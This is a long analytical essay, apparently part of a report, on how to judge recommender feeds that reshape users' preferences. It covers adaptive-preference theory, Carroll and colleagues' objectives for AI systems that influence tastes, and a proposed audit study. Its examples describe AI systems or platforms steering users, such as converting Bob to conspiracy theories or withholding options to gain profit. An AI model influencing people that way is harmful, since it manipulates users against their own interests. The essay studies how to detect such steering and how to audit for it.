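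His theory uses three definitions. An option x can be a basket of goods or, for our purposes, a mix of posts.

- *Induced preferences.* If a person lives with x for long enough, her preferences settle down to ρ(x), the preferences that x induces.
- *Adaptive preferences.* Whenever she prefers y to x with the preferences ρ(x), she also prefers y to x with the preferences ρ(y). Someone in Berlin who would rather live in Paris will still prefer Paris after moving there. Fixed tastes also meet this definition, as a special case.
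- *Improvement sequence.* This is a series of options in which she prefers each one to the last, judged by the preferences that the last one induced.

The philosopher Jon Elster and the economist Amartya Sen use "adaptive preferences" differently, to mean resignation to poor options. Elster's example is the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. In *The Welfare Economics of Adaptive Preferences*, von Weizsäcker (2005) sees a close relation between Elster's meaning and his own. A resigned person can meet von Weizsäcker's definition, so preferences that are adaptive in his sense needn't be healthy.

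Von Weizsäcker adds one assumption about what people want, the *Improvement Axiom*. Suppose a person can either stay with x for good or start at x and follow an improvement sequence, and she expects such sequences never to lead back to where they started. Under the axiom, she will choose the sequence, even though she knows her tastes will change along the way. He considers this a weak assumption, and it is the only place where he compares lives led with different tastes.

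### When welcome steps can't lead back

The proviso about going back matters because a person can welcome every step and still end up where he began. Von Weizsäcker imagines selling his piano for €500, then missing it, valuing it at €700 and buying it back at that price. If someone then gives him €200, he has the same piano and the same money as at the start, while somebody else has made €200 from the two sales. Von Weizsäcker calls such preferences *anti-adaptive*, because a person values a thing less when she has it.

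His first theorem states that adaptive preferences rule out circles, under certain conditions. The full proof is long, but von Weizsäcker gives a short one for a special case. He assumes that we can measure satisfaction on a single scale, and that each option gives most satisfaction to a person whose tastes it has formed. If U(x; q) is the satisfaction from x with preferences q, then for an improvement sequence x₀, x₁, x₂ we have

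U(x₀; ρ(x₀)) < U(x₁; ρ(x₀)) ≤ U(x₁; ρ(x₁)) < U(x₂; ρ(x₁)) ≤ U(x₂; ρ(x₂))

Each "<" is a step she welcomes, and each "≤" is the effect of getting used to the new option. Her satisfaction rises with every step and never falls in between, so she can't return to x₀, where it would be back at its starting value.

The general version needs no common scale of satisfaction, but it requires that the person prefer having more of everything and that tiny changes in the options or in her tastes not reverse a strict preference. It also places technical conditions on how her rankings under different tastes relate to one another. For example, if she can get from x to z by way of y, she must also be able to get there by way of some blend of x and z.

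The second theorem runs in the other direction. Suppose no improvement sequence goes in a circle, and what a person ends up choosing from a given budget doesn't depend on the tastes she started with. Von Weizsäcker proves that there is then a fixed function V such that

V(y) > V(x) exactly when an improvement sequence leads from x to y

Her preferences must also be adaptive. V looks like an ordinary utility function even though her tastes keep changing, so it could serve as the missing standard for judging the change. Von Weizsäcker presents the theory in his book *Freedom and Adaptive Preferences* (2024).

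### A path and a circle

Suppose Ana's feed has three possible settings: recipes, recipes mixed with music, and flamenco. Each row below gives made-up scores for all three settings, judged by the tastes Ana would have under one of them.

| Tastes induced by | Recipes | Mixed | Flamenco |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipes | 5 | 6 | 3 |
| Mixed | 4 | 7 | 8 |
| Flamenco | 3 | 6 | 10 |

Ana starts with recipes. She would refuse to jump straight to flamenco, which she scores at 3 against 5 for recipes, but she welcomes the mixed feed. Once she is used to it, she also welcomes flamenco, which she now scores at 8 against 7 for the mixed feed. She then wants no further change. Her successive scores are 5, 6, 7, 8 and 10, as in the short proof. V ranks flamenco first, the mixed feed second and recipes third.

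Now suppose the three settings are recipes, transfer rumours and arguments.

| Tastes induced by | Recipes | Rumours | Arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipes | 5 | 6 | 3 |
| Rumours | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| Arguments | 6 | 3 | 5 |

Ana welcomes each change as her feed moves from recipes to rumours, then to arguments, then back to recipes. Each setting scores 6 while it is new to her and 5 once she is used to it. This cycle could continue for years, with Ana preferring each new setting to the one before.

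Her preferences in this table are adaptive. She prefers rumours to recipes both before the switch (6 against 5) and after it (5 against 3), and the other two steps work the same way. Von Weizsäcker gives a three-option example with this pattern to show that his first theorem needs its extra conditions. A feed with only a few settings doesn't meet those conditions, because it has no blends between settings.

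The example also shows a weakness in judging a change by the person's tastes before and after it. Each of the three steps passes by both the old tastes and the new, so an auditor who checked them separately would approve them all, even though together they achieve nothing.

A circle can be harmless. Ana may like variety, like people who cook different things in summer and winter. But the circle shows that her approval of each step isn't evidence of progress. It can also leave her worse off, as with the piano. Suppose each switch adds five minutes of advertisements a night, which lowers every score by half a point. She still welcomes each change, because the new setting is worth a full point more to her at that moment. After one round she has the same recipes and fifteen more minutes of advertisements a night.

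### What an auditor could test

An auditor could look for such circles with a *cycle test*. Ana would live with one mix until her choices stopped changing. The auditor would then offer her a binding choice between that mix and the next one the platform planned to show her. If she accepted the new mix, she would live with it for a while and then choose between the two again. If she now wanted the old mix back, her preferences wouldn't be adaptive for that pair. The auditor would repeat this for each later change and check whether the mixes she accepted led back to the first one.

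The auditor has to follow the same people throughout. Suppose three users have tastes that never change:

- Eva ranks recipes first, then arguments, then rumours.
- Omar ranks arguments first, then rumours, then recipes.
- Lin ranks rumours first, then recipes, then arguments.

Of three users, two prefer rumours to recipes, two prefer arguments to rumours, and two prefer recipes to arguments. An auditor who compared only majorities would see a cycle, even though no user's preferences had moved in one. Comparing group averages, the usual method, works well for estimating an induced preference shift but could mislead here.

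Careless answers can also look like circles. Someone who picks at random will accept three changes in a row one time in eight, so 1,000 such people would produce about 125 false circles. If the auditor asked for each choice three times and counted only people who gave the same answer every time, about two would remain. Real preferences are less random, but a person nearly indifferent between two mixes will sometimes change their answer.

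The auditor should also check whether people who start with different mixes settle on the same mix when they have the same options, as von Weizsäcker's second theorem assumes. If people instead stay with whichever they started with, recipes or arguments, there may be no single V with which to compare the two.

This test would be slow. Nobody knows how long a person's tastes take to settle after their feed changes, and the seven weeks of Gauthier and colleagues' experiment on X might not be enough for even one step. Posts also change daily, so "the same mix" has to mean the same proportions of certain kinds of post, and the quality of the test depends on how well those kinds are defined.

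### Christoph Vanberg's objections

In a 2014 comment, *Adaptive Preferences, Normative Individualism, and Individual Liberty*, the economist Christoph Vanberg agrees that people often come to value what they are used to, but he finds the Improvement Axiom implausible for addiction. Drinking and smoking fit the definition of adaptive preferences well, since each drink or cigarette makes the next more attractive. A person looking ahead might still refuse to start.

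Awkwardly, V ranks heavy drinking above sobriety if a series of welcome steps leads from sobriety to heavy drinking and no such series leads back. The same would apply to a feed that gradually made Ana unable to put her phone down.

Von Weizsäcker (2016) gives a partial answer in *Akerlof, George A. and Shiller, Robert J.: Phishing for phools*, a book review. The book, which is about manipulation in markets, lists Facebook among the things people get addicted to. Von Weizsäcker treats people's choices as provisionally legitimate, but allows evidence about causes to override them, as when legislators restricted cigarette marketing after research linked smoking to lung cancer. He puts the burden of proof on the government. This is a reasonable rule for policy, but it relies on a standard from outside the theory, since lung cancer is bad for the smoker whatever V may be. If we need that kind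 of evidence to judge addictive products, V can't be the only standard for feeds either.

Vanberg also worries about coercion. In the flamenco example, V ranks flamenco above recipes, although Ana would refuse a direct switch. Someone who treated V as her true preference could change her feed to flamenco overnight for her own good, the way a parent forces a child to play the piano.

Von Weizsäcker can reply that the order of the steps is essential. For public projects, he considers only those that people accept with their existing preferences, and then asks whether they would still approve afterwards. The overnight switch fails the first step, because before it Ana scores flamenco at 3 and recipes at 5. Elsewhere, though, he praises entrepreneurs who launch products that most people would have voted against but later come to appreciate. Such an entrepreneur still has to wait for each customer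 to buy, while a platform can re-rank everybody's feed overnight without waiting for anyone.

Vanberg's most basic objection is that the Improvement Axiom is about a choice between journeys, while V ranks places. To get from the axiom to V, von Weizsäcker must also assume that the end of a journey a person prefers is better for her than its beginning, even if she wouldn't have agreed at the outset. Vanberg finds this assumption only implicit in the theory. He adds that if we care mainly about people's freedom to choose, we don't need a single correct ranking, so it doesn't matter whether preferences are adaptive.

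It seems right to accept this objection and use V only to describe where welcome steps can lead. An auditor can trace some of these paths and check whether any lead back to where they started, without claiming that Ana is better off at the end of every path.

### When the platform profits from where she ends up

Von Weizsäcker's theorems don't specify who chooses the steps. On a personalized feed, the platform usually chooses them, and it may earn more if the user ends up with some tastes rather than others. Suppose Ana starts with recipes again, and the platform can move her feed towards flamenco or arguments. It earns most if she settles on arguments.

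| Tastes induced by | Recipes | Flamenco | Arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipes | 5 | 7 | 6 |
| Flamenco | 3 | 9 | 5 |
| Arguments | 4 | 8 | 7 |

The platform offers her arguments, and she accepts because she values them at 6 and the alternative at 5. Once she is used to them, she is glad she accepted, and values them at 7 and the alternative at 4. Her preferences are adaptive, her choices don't form a cycle, and the change passes the test by both her old and new tastes. An auditor who looked only at the steps she took would find nothing wrong.

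With her new tastes, Ana would still prefer flamenco to arguments, by 8 to 7, and she would stay with flamenco if she moved to it. V therefore ranks flamenco highest, but the platform doesn't offer her that step because it earns more from arguments. An auditor could discover this by offering users mixes that the platform has left out. If many of them accepted and later didn't want to go back, the platform would have to explain why it had never suggested those mixes.

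Suppose instead that living with arguments lowers Ana's score for flamenco from 8 to 6. She will then refuse to leave arguments for flamenco, but if she had gone to flamenco first, she would refuse to leave it for arguments. The second theorem no longer applies, because she can end up in either place depending on the route, and V can't compare the two. This is the original problem again, since she prefers A after living with A and B after living with B. But now a company with money at stake chooses which one she lives with first.

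Von Weizsäcker's view of influence gives the platform some support. He regards people's influence on one another as a normal part of a free society, and notes that parents and teachers constantly try to shape children's tastes. But he also notes that parents make sacrifices to do this and are rewarded only because they love their children. The platform gains more if Ana ends up preferring arguments, whether or not that suits her. We can't infer from her later contentment which motive guided the changes to her feed, since she would be content with either outcome.

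Steedman argues that in such cases we have to ask how a preference came about as well as what it is. Von Weizsäcker's theory doesn't cover that question, but it does suggest that an auditor would need a record of which mixes the platform could have offered Ana, and when, as well as the ones she accepted. At the outset Ana scores flamenco at 7 and arguments at 6, so given both options she would have chosen flamenco. The platform steered her to arguments by offering them as the only alternative to recipes. It could also do this by offering flamenco later, once her tastes had settled on arguments.

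## Which of a person's wants should a feed answer to

An aligned feed would give Ana what she wants, but she wants different things in week 1 and week 10, and she might have come to want something else on a chronological feed. We could also ask what she would want if she made no mistakes, or what she would like to want. Each of these wants gives a different standard for judging the feed. Carroll and colleagues compare eight standards, each written as an objective that a system could maximize. Economists have proposed others, some of which consider only people's options or the rules they live under.

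### Eight objectives

All eight objectives use the reward function R_θ, which scores a step as a person with tastes θ would. They differ in which tastes they use for θ.

| Objective | Tastes that score each step | What an auditor has to observe |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those she has at that step | Her ratings as she goes along |
| Final reward | Those she has at the end | Her verdict on the whole period, looking back |
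| Initial reward | Those she had at the start | Her tastes in week 1, and how they apply to later posts |
| Natural-shift reward | Those she would have had on the baseline | The tastes of a similar group on the baseline |
| Constrained real-time reward | Those she has at that step, but the feed must not alter how her tastes develop | How tastes develop in both groups |
| Myopic reward | Those she has now, counting only the next step | Her ratings, and how the platform trains the feed |
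| Privileged reward | One fixed set that someone has picked as correct | Evidence for that pick |
| Unambiguous desirability | Every set she could come to have | Judgments from people with each of those tastes |

Unambiguous desirability needs a more exact definition. Let EU_θ(π) be the total score we expect from policy π if the same tastes θ judge every step. Then π is unambiguously desirable if

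EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π₀) for every θ that some policy could bring about

The baseline π₀ always passes this test, even when a better policy is available. So Carroll and colleagues add *Pareto efficiency*, which rules out a policy if another passing policy scores at least as high by every set of tastes and higher by at least one.

### Bob, Derek and Ana

Over three steps, turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist still earns more real-time reward than not converting him, 100 points to 30. The gap widens to 300 to 30 under final reward, because the converted Bob's tastes also apply to the first step, which he hated at the time. Under initial reward, converting him scores worse than not converting him, because three steps of conspiracy theories score −300 by his original tastes.

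Carroll and colleagues adapt their next case from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it doesn't make him happy. He isn't pursuing it, and his AI assistant could motivate him to start. If he becomes a poet, he will dislike the life and score each step of it at −10. Suppose that each step is a day, and that Derek would have scored it at 10 before he started. Then 100 days of writing total about 1,000 points by his initial wants, but about −1,000 by the wants he has as a poet.

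A system that serves only a person's original wants can still have a reason to change them. Suppose Derek wants to be a poet but can't become one without coming to dislike it. To serve his original want, the system has to change him.

Ana's gradual move from recipes to flamenco is an example of a welcome new interest. Her scores for recipes, the mixed feed and flamenco were 5, 6 and 3 at first. They were 4, 7 and 8 once she was used to the mixed feed, and 3, 6 and 10 once she was used to flamenco. We assume that she gets used to each feed within a week and that the system plans for ten weeks. The table shows the best policy under each objective, ignoring changes in the last week that come too late to affect her tastes.

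| Objective | Bob | Derek | Ana |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Convert him | Leave him alone | Mixed feed for a week, then flamenco |
| Final | Convert him | Push him into poetry until the last step | Flamenco from the start |
| Initial | Leave him alone | Push him into poetry | Mixed feed throughout |
| Natural-shift | Leave him alone | Push him into poetry | Mixed feed throughout |
| Constrained real-time | Leave him alone | Leave him alone | Recipes throughout |
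| Myopic | Leave him alone | Push him into poetry | Mixed feed for a week, then flamenco |
| Privileged | Depends on the tastes picked | Depends on the tastes picked | Depends on the tastes picked |
| Unambiguous desirability, with Pareto efficiency | Leave him alone | Leave him alone | Mixed feed, with at most three weeks of flamenco |

The three-week limit comes from Ana's original tastes. By those tastes, ten weeks of recipes score 50 points. Three weeks of flamenco and seven of the mixed feed score 9 + 42 = 51, but four weeks of flamenco and six of the mixed feed score only 12 + 36 = 48.

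If we think that Bob and Derek should both be left alone, we can't always favor earlier tastes or always favor later ones, because only Bob's earlier tastes and Derek's later tastes give that answer. Someone could choose which tastes to use for each of them separately, but would need a reason from outside the model. Carroll and colleagues present their verdicts as value judgments that readers may reject, and some people would say that the poetry is worth the misery.

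Only constrained real-time reward and unambiguous desirability protect both men without anyone having to choose which wants count. The caution that protects the men also limits or prevents Ana's new interest.

### Old wants and inflated scores

Initial reward has another weakness, which Carroll and colleagues call *reward lock-in*. If Bob already believes in conspiracy theories when the system learns his tastes, the best policy under this objective is to keep showing them to him. If he then loses interest by chance, the best policy is to revive his interest. Asking him again every month may not help, because while he believes the theories, he will ask for more of them.

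For feeds, "initial" usually means the day the measurements began. Many users have already been on the platform for years, so a feed that served their initial wants could preserve whatever changes the platform had already caused. Natural-shift reward lets people's tastes change, but only as they would have on the baseline. It also fails in Derek's case, because he would have stayed ambitious without his assistant.

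Real-time reward can override a wish that a person never gives up, even though it seems to respect people more by having the person living through each moment score it. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, a person normally scores being left alone at 5 and being influenced at 0. After being influenced, she scores everything 20 points higher, so being left alone gets 25 and being influenced gets 20. She would rather be left alone in both states. Yet over three steps, leaving her alone earns 15, while influencing her twice and then stopping earns 0 + 20 + 25 = 45.

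If Ana scores everything higher when she is giddy, a feed could raise her scores by showing her clips that make her giddy, even if she would rather skip those clips in either mood. The higher scores would show that a giddier life is better for her only if her scores in the two moods were on a common scale, and app ratings don't supply one.

### Asking every version of the person

Unambiguous desirability needs no common scale, because it compares outcomes only within each set of tastes. It also allows some influence. Carroll and colleagues imagine Taylor, who can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. Taylor would prefer cooking after becoming a cook and teaching after becoming a teacher, but in either case would agree with the present Taylor that staying undecided is the worst outcome. Under this standard, an AI system may therefore push Taylor toward either career.

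The Pareto efficiency condition is useful against a platform that profits from where its users end up. In the earlier example, a platform led Ana from recipes to arguments by never offering her flamenco. All three sets of tastes she could have had score arguments above recipes (6 to 5, 5 to 3 and 7 to 4), so the change is unambiguously desirable. But all three also score flamenco above arguments (7 to 6, 9 to 5 and 8 to 7), so the platform's policy isn't Pareto efficient.

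Economists arrived at a similar standard without assuming any scores. *Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2008) considers people whose choices depend on *ancillary conditions*, which are circumstances that shouldn't matter to someone choosing on their behalf, such as the time of the decision or the default option. It defines x as *unambiguously chosen* over y if the person never chooses y when x is available, under any ancillary conditions.

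This relation can't be circular. If Ana unambiguously chose recipes over rumours, rumours over arguments and arguments over recipes, she couldn't choose any of them when offered all three. Bernheim and Rangel also prove that the relation never ranks what a person picks from a set below another option in that set. Any other criterion with this property leaves at least as many comparisons undecided.

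We can treat the tastes a feed has given Ana as an ancillary condition. Bernheim and Rangel show that if her choices under each condition maximize some utility function, and she could face every set of options under every condition, then "unambiguously chosen" means "preferred by all her selves". This is close to unambiguous desirability, but it compares any two options rather than each option with a baseline.

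It also deals with the earlier circle of recipes, rumours and arguments. Each step is an improvement by Ana's tastes just before and just after it, but her remaining set of tastes ranks the two options the other way, so no step is an unambiguous improvement.

Ambiguity has different consequences under the two standards. Suppose every taste Ana could have ranks recipes above arguments, until a new feed gives some users a taste for arguments. Recipes are then no longer unambiguously chosen over arguments, so a platform could escape the criticism by creating users who disagree with it. Under unambiguous desirability, even one taste that disfavors the new feed counts against it, so the platform has to justify the change.

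Bernheim and Rangel also decline to say whether Ana's choice a day ahead should outweigh her choice on the night. Some would trust the earlier choice because she makes it away from temptation, and others the later one because people fully appreciate a reward only in the moment. Bernheim and Rangel argue that choices alone can't settle this, and would count both unless there is a good reason to exclude one.

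To apply either standard, an auditor needs to know how Ana would judge things if she had tastes she doesn't have yet. Carroll and colleagues suggest learning this from a large and varied group of people, some of whom already have those tastes. Flamenco fans would stand in for the fan Ana might become, assuming that people in the same state of mind judge alike. The auditor also has to choose a baseline, since a feed can't literally do nothing. In an example about clickbait, Carroll and colleagues count showing ordinary news as doing nothing, and admit that this is somewhat arbitrary.

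### What a person would like to want

In 1971, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued that persons are distinctive because they care which desires move them. A drug addict may crave a drug and also wish not to. That wish is a *second-order preference*, a preference about which preferences to have.

Second-order preferences can distinguish cases that none of the eight objectives can. They can explain why Diana's AI trainer seems more acceptable than the system that converts Bob. Diana presumably wants to become someone who likes exercise, while Bob doesn't want to become someone who likes conspiracy theories. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their model can represent these preferences only indirectly, and suggest letting the reward function also score changes from one state of mind to another.

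Second-order preferences can change too. The converted Bob may be proud that he has seen through the official story. If we ask only the original Bob, we are again trusting his initial preferences, this time about what he wants to want. People can also give flattering answers about who they want to be, as they can about what they want to watch.

People often develop interests without having wished for them beforehand. In week 1 Ana had never thought about flamenco, so she had no opinion on becoming a fan. A feed that taught her to like it would fail a strict version of this standard, which requires a prior wish, but pass a weaker one, which requires only that she didn't object. An auditor would have to ask her beforehand whether she would like to become someone who enjoys flamenco, and ask again afterwards.

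### Wants with the mistakes removed

Purified preferences, which leave out a person's errors, are a form of privileged reward in the terms of the eight objectives. An example is Allcott and colleagues' estimate of how long people would use apps if they had no self-control problems.

The method is most convincing when the mistake is easy to identify. Thoma (2021), in *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics*, gives the example of a vegetarian with a sweet tooth who avoids mince pies because he doesn't know that they contain no meat. We can disregard that choice and still be guided by what he wants. The case would be similar if Ana watched a diet video because of a false claim.

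Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden's objection applies when analysts go further and assume that consistent preferences lie beneath every inconsistent choice. Thoma turns it into a dilemma. If the hidden preferences are real states of mind, people act against their own better judgment whenever their choices are inconsistent, which is implausible. If the preferences are hypothetical, they may not be the person's own. Someone who already knew everything in print might not want to read, and a fully informed Ana would have no use for documentaries, but that doesn't show that reading or watching documentaries is a waste of time for people who know less.

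Thoma thinks purification could avoid this problem if it starts from a person's actual concerns and corrects only the reasoning that leads from them to a choice. Even then, it would not address the third view's concern about feeds. By week 8, Ana may know all the facts, plan ahead, keep to her plan and still choose arguments. An analyst would find no mistake to remove, because purification corrects errors in how she pursues her tastes and leaves the tastes as they are. A test based on purified wants would therefore pass a feed that thoroughly reshaped her tastes, as well as one that taught her to love flamenco.

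An auditor would need evidence of each mistake, such as a false belief or a broken plan. Bernheim and Rangel allow analysts to exclude choices on such grounds but want them to state and defend each exclusion. Sugden counts them among the purifiers. Thoma argues that their approach survives his criticism because it can leave two options unranked when a person's choices conflict.

### Judging the options or the rules

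Sugden himself proposes an *opportunity criterion*, which avoids ranking outcomes. As Thoma describes it, a person is better off when she keeps all her existing options and gains at least one more. This suits people whose tastes change, because whatever Ana comes to want, she has at least as good a chance of getting it as before.

The criterion works well for controls. If X adds a switch that removes arguments and leaves everything else available, Ana has more options. The app limits in Allcott and colleagues' experiment also added an option, even though most people used them to restrict themselves.

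The criterion is much less useful for judging a ranking. If Ana's options are all the posts she could find by searching, re-ranking her feed leaves them unchanged, however much it changes what she sees. If her options are the posts on her screen, almost every update removes some and adds others, and the criterion gives an auditor no way to judge the change. An auditor could measure the effort it takes to reach a post, but would then have to weigh easier access to some posts against harder access to others, and the criterion doesn't include weights. An auditor using it would have no grounds to object to the flamenco feed as long as the recipes stayed easy to reach.

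Viktor Vanberg (not Christoph Vanberg, the economist who criticized the Improvement Axiom) judges arrangements by people's choices rather than their options. Under his *choice individualism*, an arrangement is legitimate if the people under it agree to it through voluntary, informed choices. He contrasts this with collecting people's utilities and calculating what is best for them, which treats them as measuring points. Changing tastes pose no special difficulty for his view, because people can only choose with the preferences they have at the time.

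For feeds, the question would be whether Ana has agreed to the rules the platform uses to pick her posts. If the platform told her it would sometimes try unfamiliar music on her, she might well accept, and then her love of flamenco would be unobjectionable. An auditor would check what the platform told her, whether she could refuse, and what she would have lost by refusing.

Even informed people can go along with whatever someone puts in front of them. Scott Halpern and colleagues asked seriously ill patients to choose in advance between care aimed at comfort and care aimed at prolonging life. When the form had comfort already ticked, 77% chose it, compared with 66% when nothing was ticked and 43% when life extension was ticked. The researchers then explained that they had assigned the forms at random and offered everyone a chance to switch, but only two of the 132 patients did. If a ticked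 box can have this effect on a decision about dying, a user's click on "I agree" is weak evidence that she endorses her feed.

### Goods that don't depend on taste

We could also leave preferences out altogether. On *objective accounts* of welfare, some things, such as health, knowledge and friendship, are good for people whether or not they want them. Under the related *capability approach*, which Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum developed, well-being depends on what people are actually able to do and be.

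These accounts solve the problem of the changing standard, since a feed can't make lost sleep healthy by making Ana content with it. In weeks 9 and 10, when the half hour before bed deprives her of sleep she needs, that loss would count against the feed even if her choices and ratings didn't show it. Flamenco would probably count in the feed's favour, because she has learned to follow something difficult.

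An auditor would measure sleep, knowledge, time with friends, or how easily someone can put the phone down when she decides to. These are easier to measure than hypothetical tastes, but someone has to decide what goes on the list and how much each item counts. If artistic achievement ranks above contentment, the auditor would conclude that Derek should go back to his poems. The auditor would also mark down a harmless evening of football if documentaries rank higher, even though Ana enjoys it by all her tastes, early and late. Capability accounts reduce this risk because they assess whether she could do otherwise and leave the choice to her.

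### Where the standards agree

The standards don't conflict on simple improvements. If a feed replaces Ana's dull recipes with better ones, and her tastes develop as they would have anyway, the feed passes every standard that applies.

There is some agreement even when tastes change. In the flamenco example, Ana would rank the mixed feed above recipes whichever of her possible tastes she had. All the objectives except constrained real-time reward therefore favour the mixed feed, as does Bernheim and Rangel's relation. Sugden could accept it if Ana can still get recipes alone, and Viktor Vanberg could accept it if she agreed to it.

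The criteria disagree about the next step, from the mixed feed to flamenco permanently. Ana accepts this step and is later glad of it, but by her week-1 tastes it leaves her with something worse than she started with. Initial reward, natural-shift reward and unambiguous desirability in effect reject the step for that reason. Myopic reward and choice individualism leave the decision to Ana's tastes at the time of the choice. Final reward counts only her later tastes, so the system would switch her to flamenco overnight. Real-time reward only slightly favors the gradual route, which scores 94 over ten weeks, compared with 93 for the overnight switch.

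A permanent veto for old tastes seems too strong, since it would rule out many hobbies and much education. But the case for letting Ana decide at the time applies only if she actually makes a decision. A platform that re-ranks her feed without asking can't appeal to her consent, so it is reasonable to hold such changes to the stricter test, that she would be no worse off as judged by any of the tastes she might come to have. To lead her further, the platform should ask her, tell her what it is doing, and include the alternatives that would earn it less. Even an honest offer can turn out badly, as Derek's poetry does, so she also needs an easy way to go back.

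## An audit that could tell service from reshaping, and who could run it

Several of the standards for judging Ana's feed depend on what she would have come to want on a different feed, which nobody has measured. One study could measure this for groups of people like her by combining the methods described so far. It would randomly assign people to feeds for six months and test their tastes on clips the platform had no part in choosing. It would then switch off the personalized feed to see which changes last.

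### Assigning the feeds

The best participants would be people about to join the platform, because its feed can't yet have shaped their tastes. Such adults are hard to find, so most participants would probably be existing users who reset their recommendations. A reset clears the platform's record of a user, hₜ, but doesn't change her state, sₜ. If five years on TikTok have already moved her tastes as far as they will go, putting her back on its feed will show no effect, though taking her off it might. The researchers should report results for new and reset users separately.

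Everyone first names 30 accounts to follow, so that a chronological feed has something to show. The researchers then randomly give each person one of three feeds:

- the platform's personalized feed
- the newest posts from the accounts she follows
- no feed, only search and the pages of individual accounts

The chronological group shows the effect of prediction, and the group without a feed shows the effect of having a feed at all. A chronological feed still applies rules about what to include and in what order, as Angus, Burgess and Third (2026) point out in *Australia Wants an Off Switch for 'The Algorithm.' That's the Wrong Fix*. The study could report the shift relative to each group.

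### Measuring tastes outside the feed

Participants use a separate research app before anyone sees a feed, and again after three, six and nine months. The platform has no access to the app, so it can't adjust its feed to the answers. The app takes four measurements.

- *Advance choices.* Each participant picks ten clips for the next evening from a set of probe items. The app then plays her those clips and no others, so the choice is binding.
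- *A test stream.* She swipes through 50 clips while the app logs which ones she finishes. If she finishes arguments that she wouldn't pick a day ahead, the gap is a sign of impulse.
- *Second-order preferences.* For each of 20 topics, she says whether she would like to become someone who enjoys it more, less or about as much as now, or has no opinion.
- *Knowledge.* A short quiz, for example on telling styles of music apart, checks whether she has learned something that makes a topic more rewarding.

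The second-order answers show whether a shift went against what the person had said she would like to enjoy, but they can't show whether the shift happened.

### Using simulated accounts to find the direction

A platform may push people in different directions, so their shifts could cancel out in the average. To prevent this, the researchers sort participants into twelve types by what they finished in the first test stream, and write a behaviour policy for each. They run 20 copies of each policy on the personalized feed and 20 on the chronological one. That makes 480 simulated accounts, fewer than half as many as Morosini and colleagues ran on X.

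For person i and topic k, let gᵢₖ be +1 if the personalized feed shows her type more of the topic than the chronological feed does, −1 if it shows less, and 0 if the difference could be chance. Let cᵢₖ be the number of clips on the topic among her ten advance choices. Her shift in the direction of the platform's pressure is

Dᵢ = Σ gᵢₖ × (cᵢₖ after six months − cᵢₖ at the start), summed over the topics k

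Suppose the platform pushes Ana towards arguments and her neighbour Ravi away from them. Ana goes from picking arguments two times in ten to six, and Ravi goes from six to two. Their average is four before and after, so comparing averages would show no change. But each scores +4 on this topic, because each moved by four picks in the direction the platform pushed. The researchers calculate D in the same way for people on the baselines, whose scores show how much tastes would have drifted in that direction anyway.

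### Which results would support which view

After six months, everyone on the personalized feed moves to the chronological one for three months. A random half of them also unfollow the accounts they added during the study, to test whether those accounts sustain new tastes.

| Measurement | If feeds satisfy existing wants | If feeds serve impulses | If feeds change wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advance choices after six months | Same as on the baselines | Same as on the baselines | Shifted in the direction of the platform's pressure |
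| Clips finished in the test stream | Match the advance choices | Include many that people wouldn't choose in advance | Match the advance choices better over time, because the choices have moved |
| After the personalized feed is off | People search for the same topics themselves | People watch less of the topics and don't search for them | People keep choosing the new topics, at least for a while |

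Each view could be right about different topics or people. Ana's record would fit the second column in week 1 and the third by week 8.

If advance choices have shifted and the quiz shows no learning, growing skill can't be the reason for the shift. If people have also learned a lot, the reason could be either skill or a change of taste.

### How many people it would take

X's algorithm moved opinions by about 0.12 standard deviations in seven weeks, so the audit should be able to detect a shift in tastes of about 0.1. The number of people needed in each group is

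n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d²

Here d is the shift, measured in standard deviations. The 1.96 comes from testing at the 5% level, and the 0.84 from requiring an 80% chance of detecting a real shift of that size. Each row below adds one assumption to those above it.

| Assumption | People per group |
|---|---|
| The shift is 0.1, and everyone complies and stays | 1,570 |
| Only 85% keep to their assigned feed | 2,170 |
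| 5% stop answering each month for nine months | 3,450 |
| First and last answers correlate at 0.6, and the researchers adjust for the first | 2,200 |

Imperfect compliance dilutes the measured shift. If 15% of people ignore their assignment, a shift of 0.1 looks like 0.085, and the required sample size rises by about 38%. Testing the personalized feed against two baselines instead of one, with a stricter significance threshold to match, adds about a fifth to every sample size.

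Three groups of 3,450 come to 10,350 people, about 1,000 more than took part in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge. That study found an effect of 0.027 standard deviations on polarization. Detecting a shift in tastes that small would require about 21,500 people per group, even if everyone complied.

A study of this size could also be informative if it found no effect. If 2,170 people per group answered and the groups came out equal, the researchers could rule out an average shift of more than about 0.07 among people who kept to their feeds.

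### How long it should run, and who would leave

The six-month study length is a guess. TikTok donors' daily viewing time was still higher after four months than in their first weeks, which suggests that seven weeks would be too short. If the shift is still growing between the third and sixth months, the researchers should extend the study.

Longer studies lose more people, and recruiting extra participants doesn't fix this if the feed influences who leaves. Suppose that half of each group pick arguments two times in ten, the other half pick them six times in ten, and nobody's tastes change. On the chronological feed everyone stays, so the average is 4 in ten. On the personalized feed, 40% of those who like arguments less quit the platform and the study. The average among those who remain is 4.5, which makes it look as if the feed increased people's taste for arguments.

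Because the research app is separate from the platform, the researchers can keep paying people to answer after they quit the feed. They should count those people in the group they started in. Quitting is itself a result, and a platform's figures on active users would leave it out.

### What auditors check under European law

A platform could run this study most easily, since it can assign feeds on phones as well as computers. It also has the most to lose from a bad result, so someone else should check the work. Article 37 of the European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) already requires platforms with more than 45 million users a month in the EU to pay for an independent audit every year. According to DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025), three large accounting firms, EY, Deloitte and KPMG, did 17 of the first 19 audits.

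Chapman (2025), in *From Ambiguity to Accountability*, compares how the first auditors checked whether users' choices really change their recommendations.

| Platform | What the auditor did |
|---|---|
| Facebook | Read Facebook's description of the system and looked at sample changes |
| Pinterest | Examined documentation and code |
| Snap | Checked whether a sample of systems had gone through Snap's own testing and approval |
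| YouTube | Compared recommendations before and after changing the options |
| X | Planned tests but lacked the resources to carry them out |

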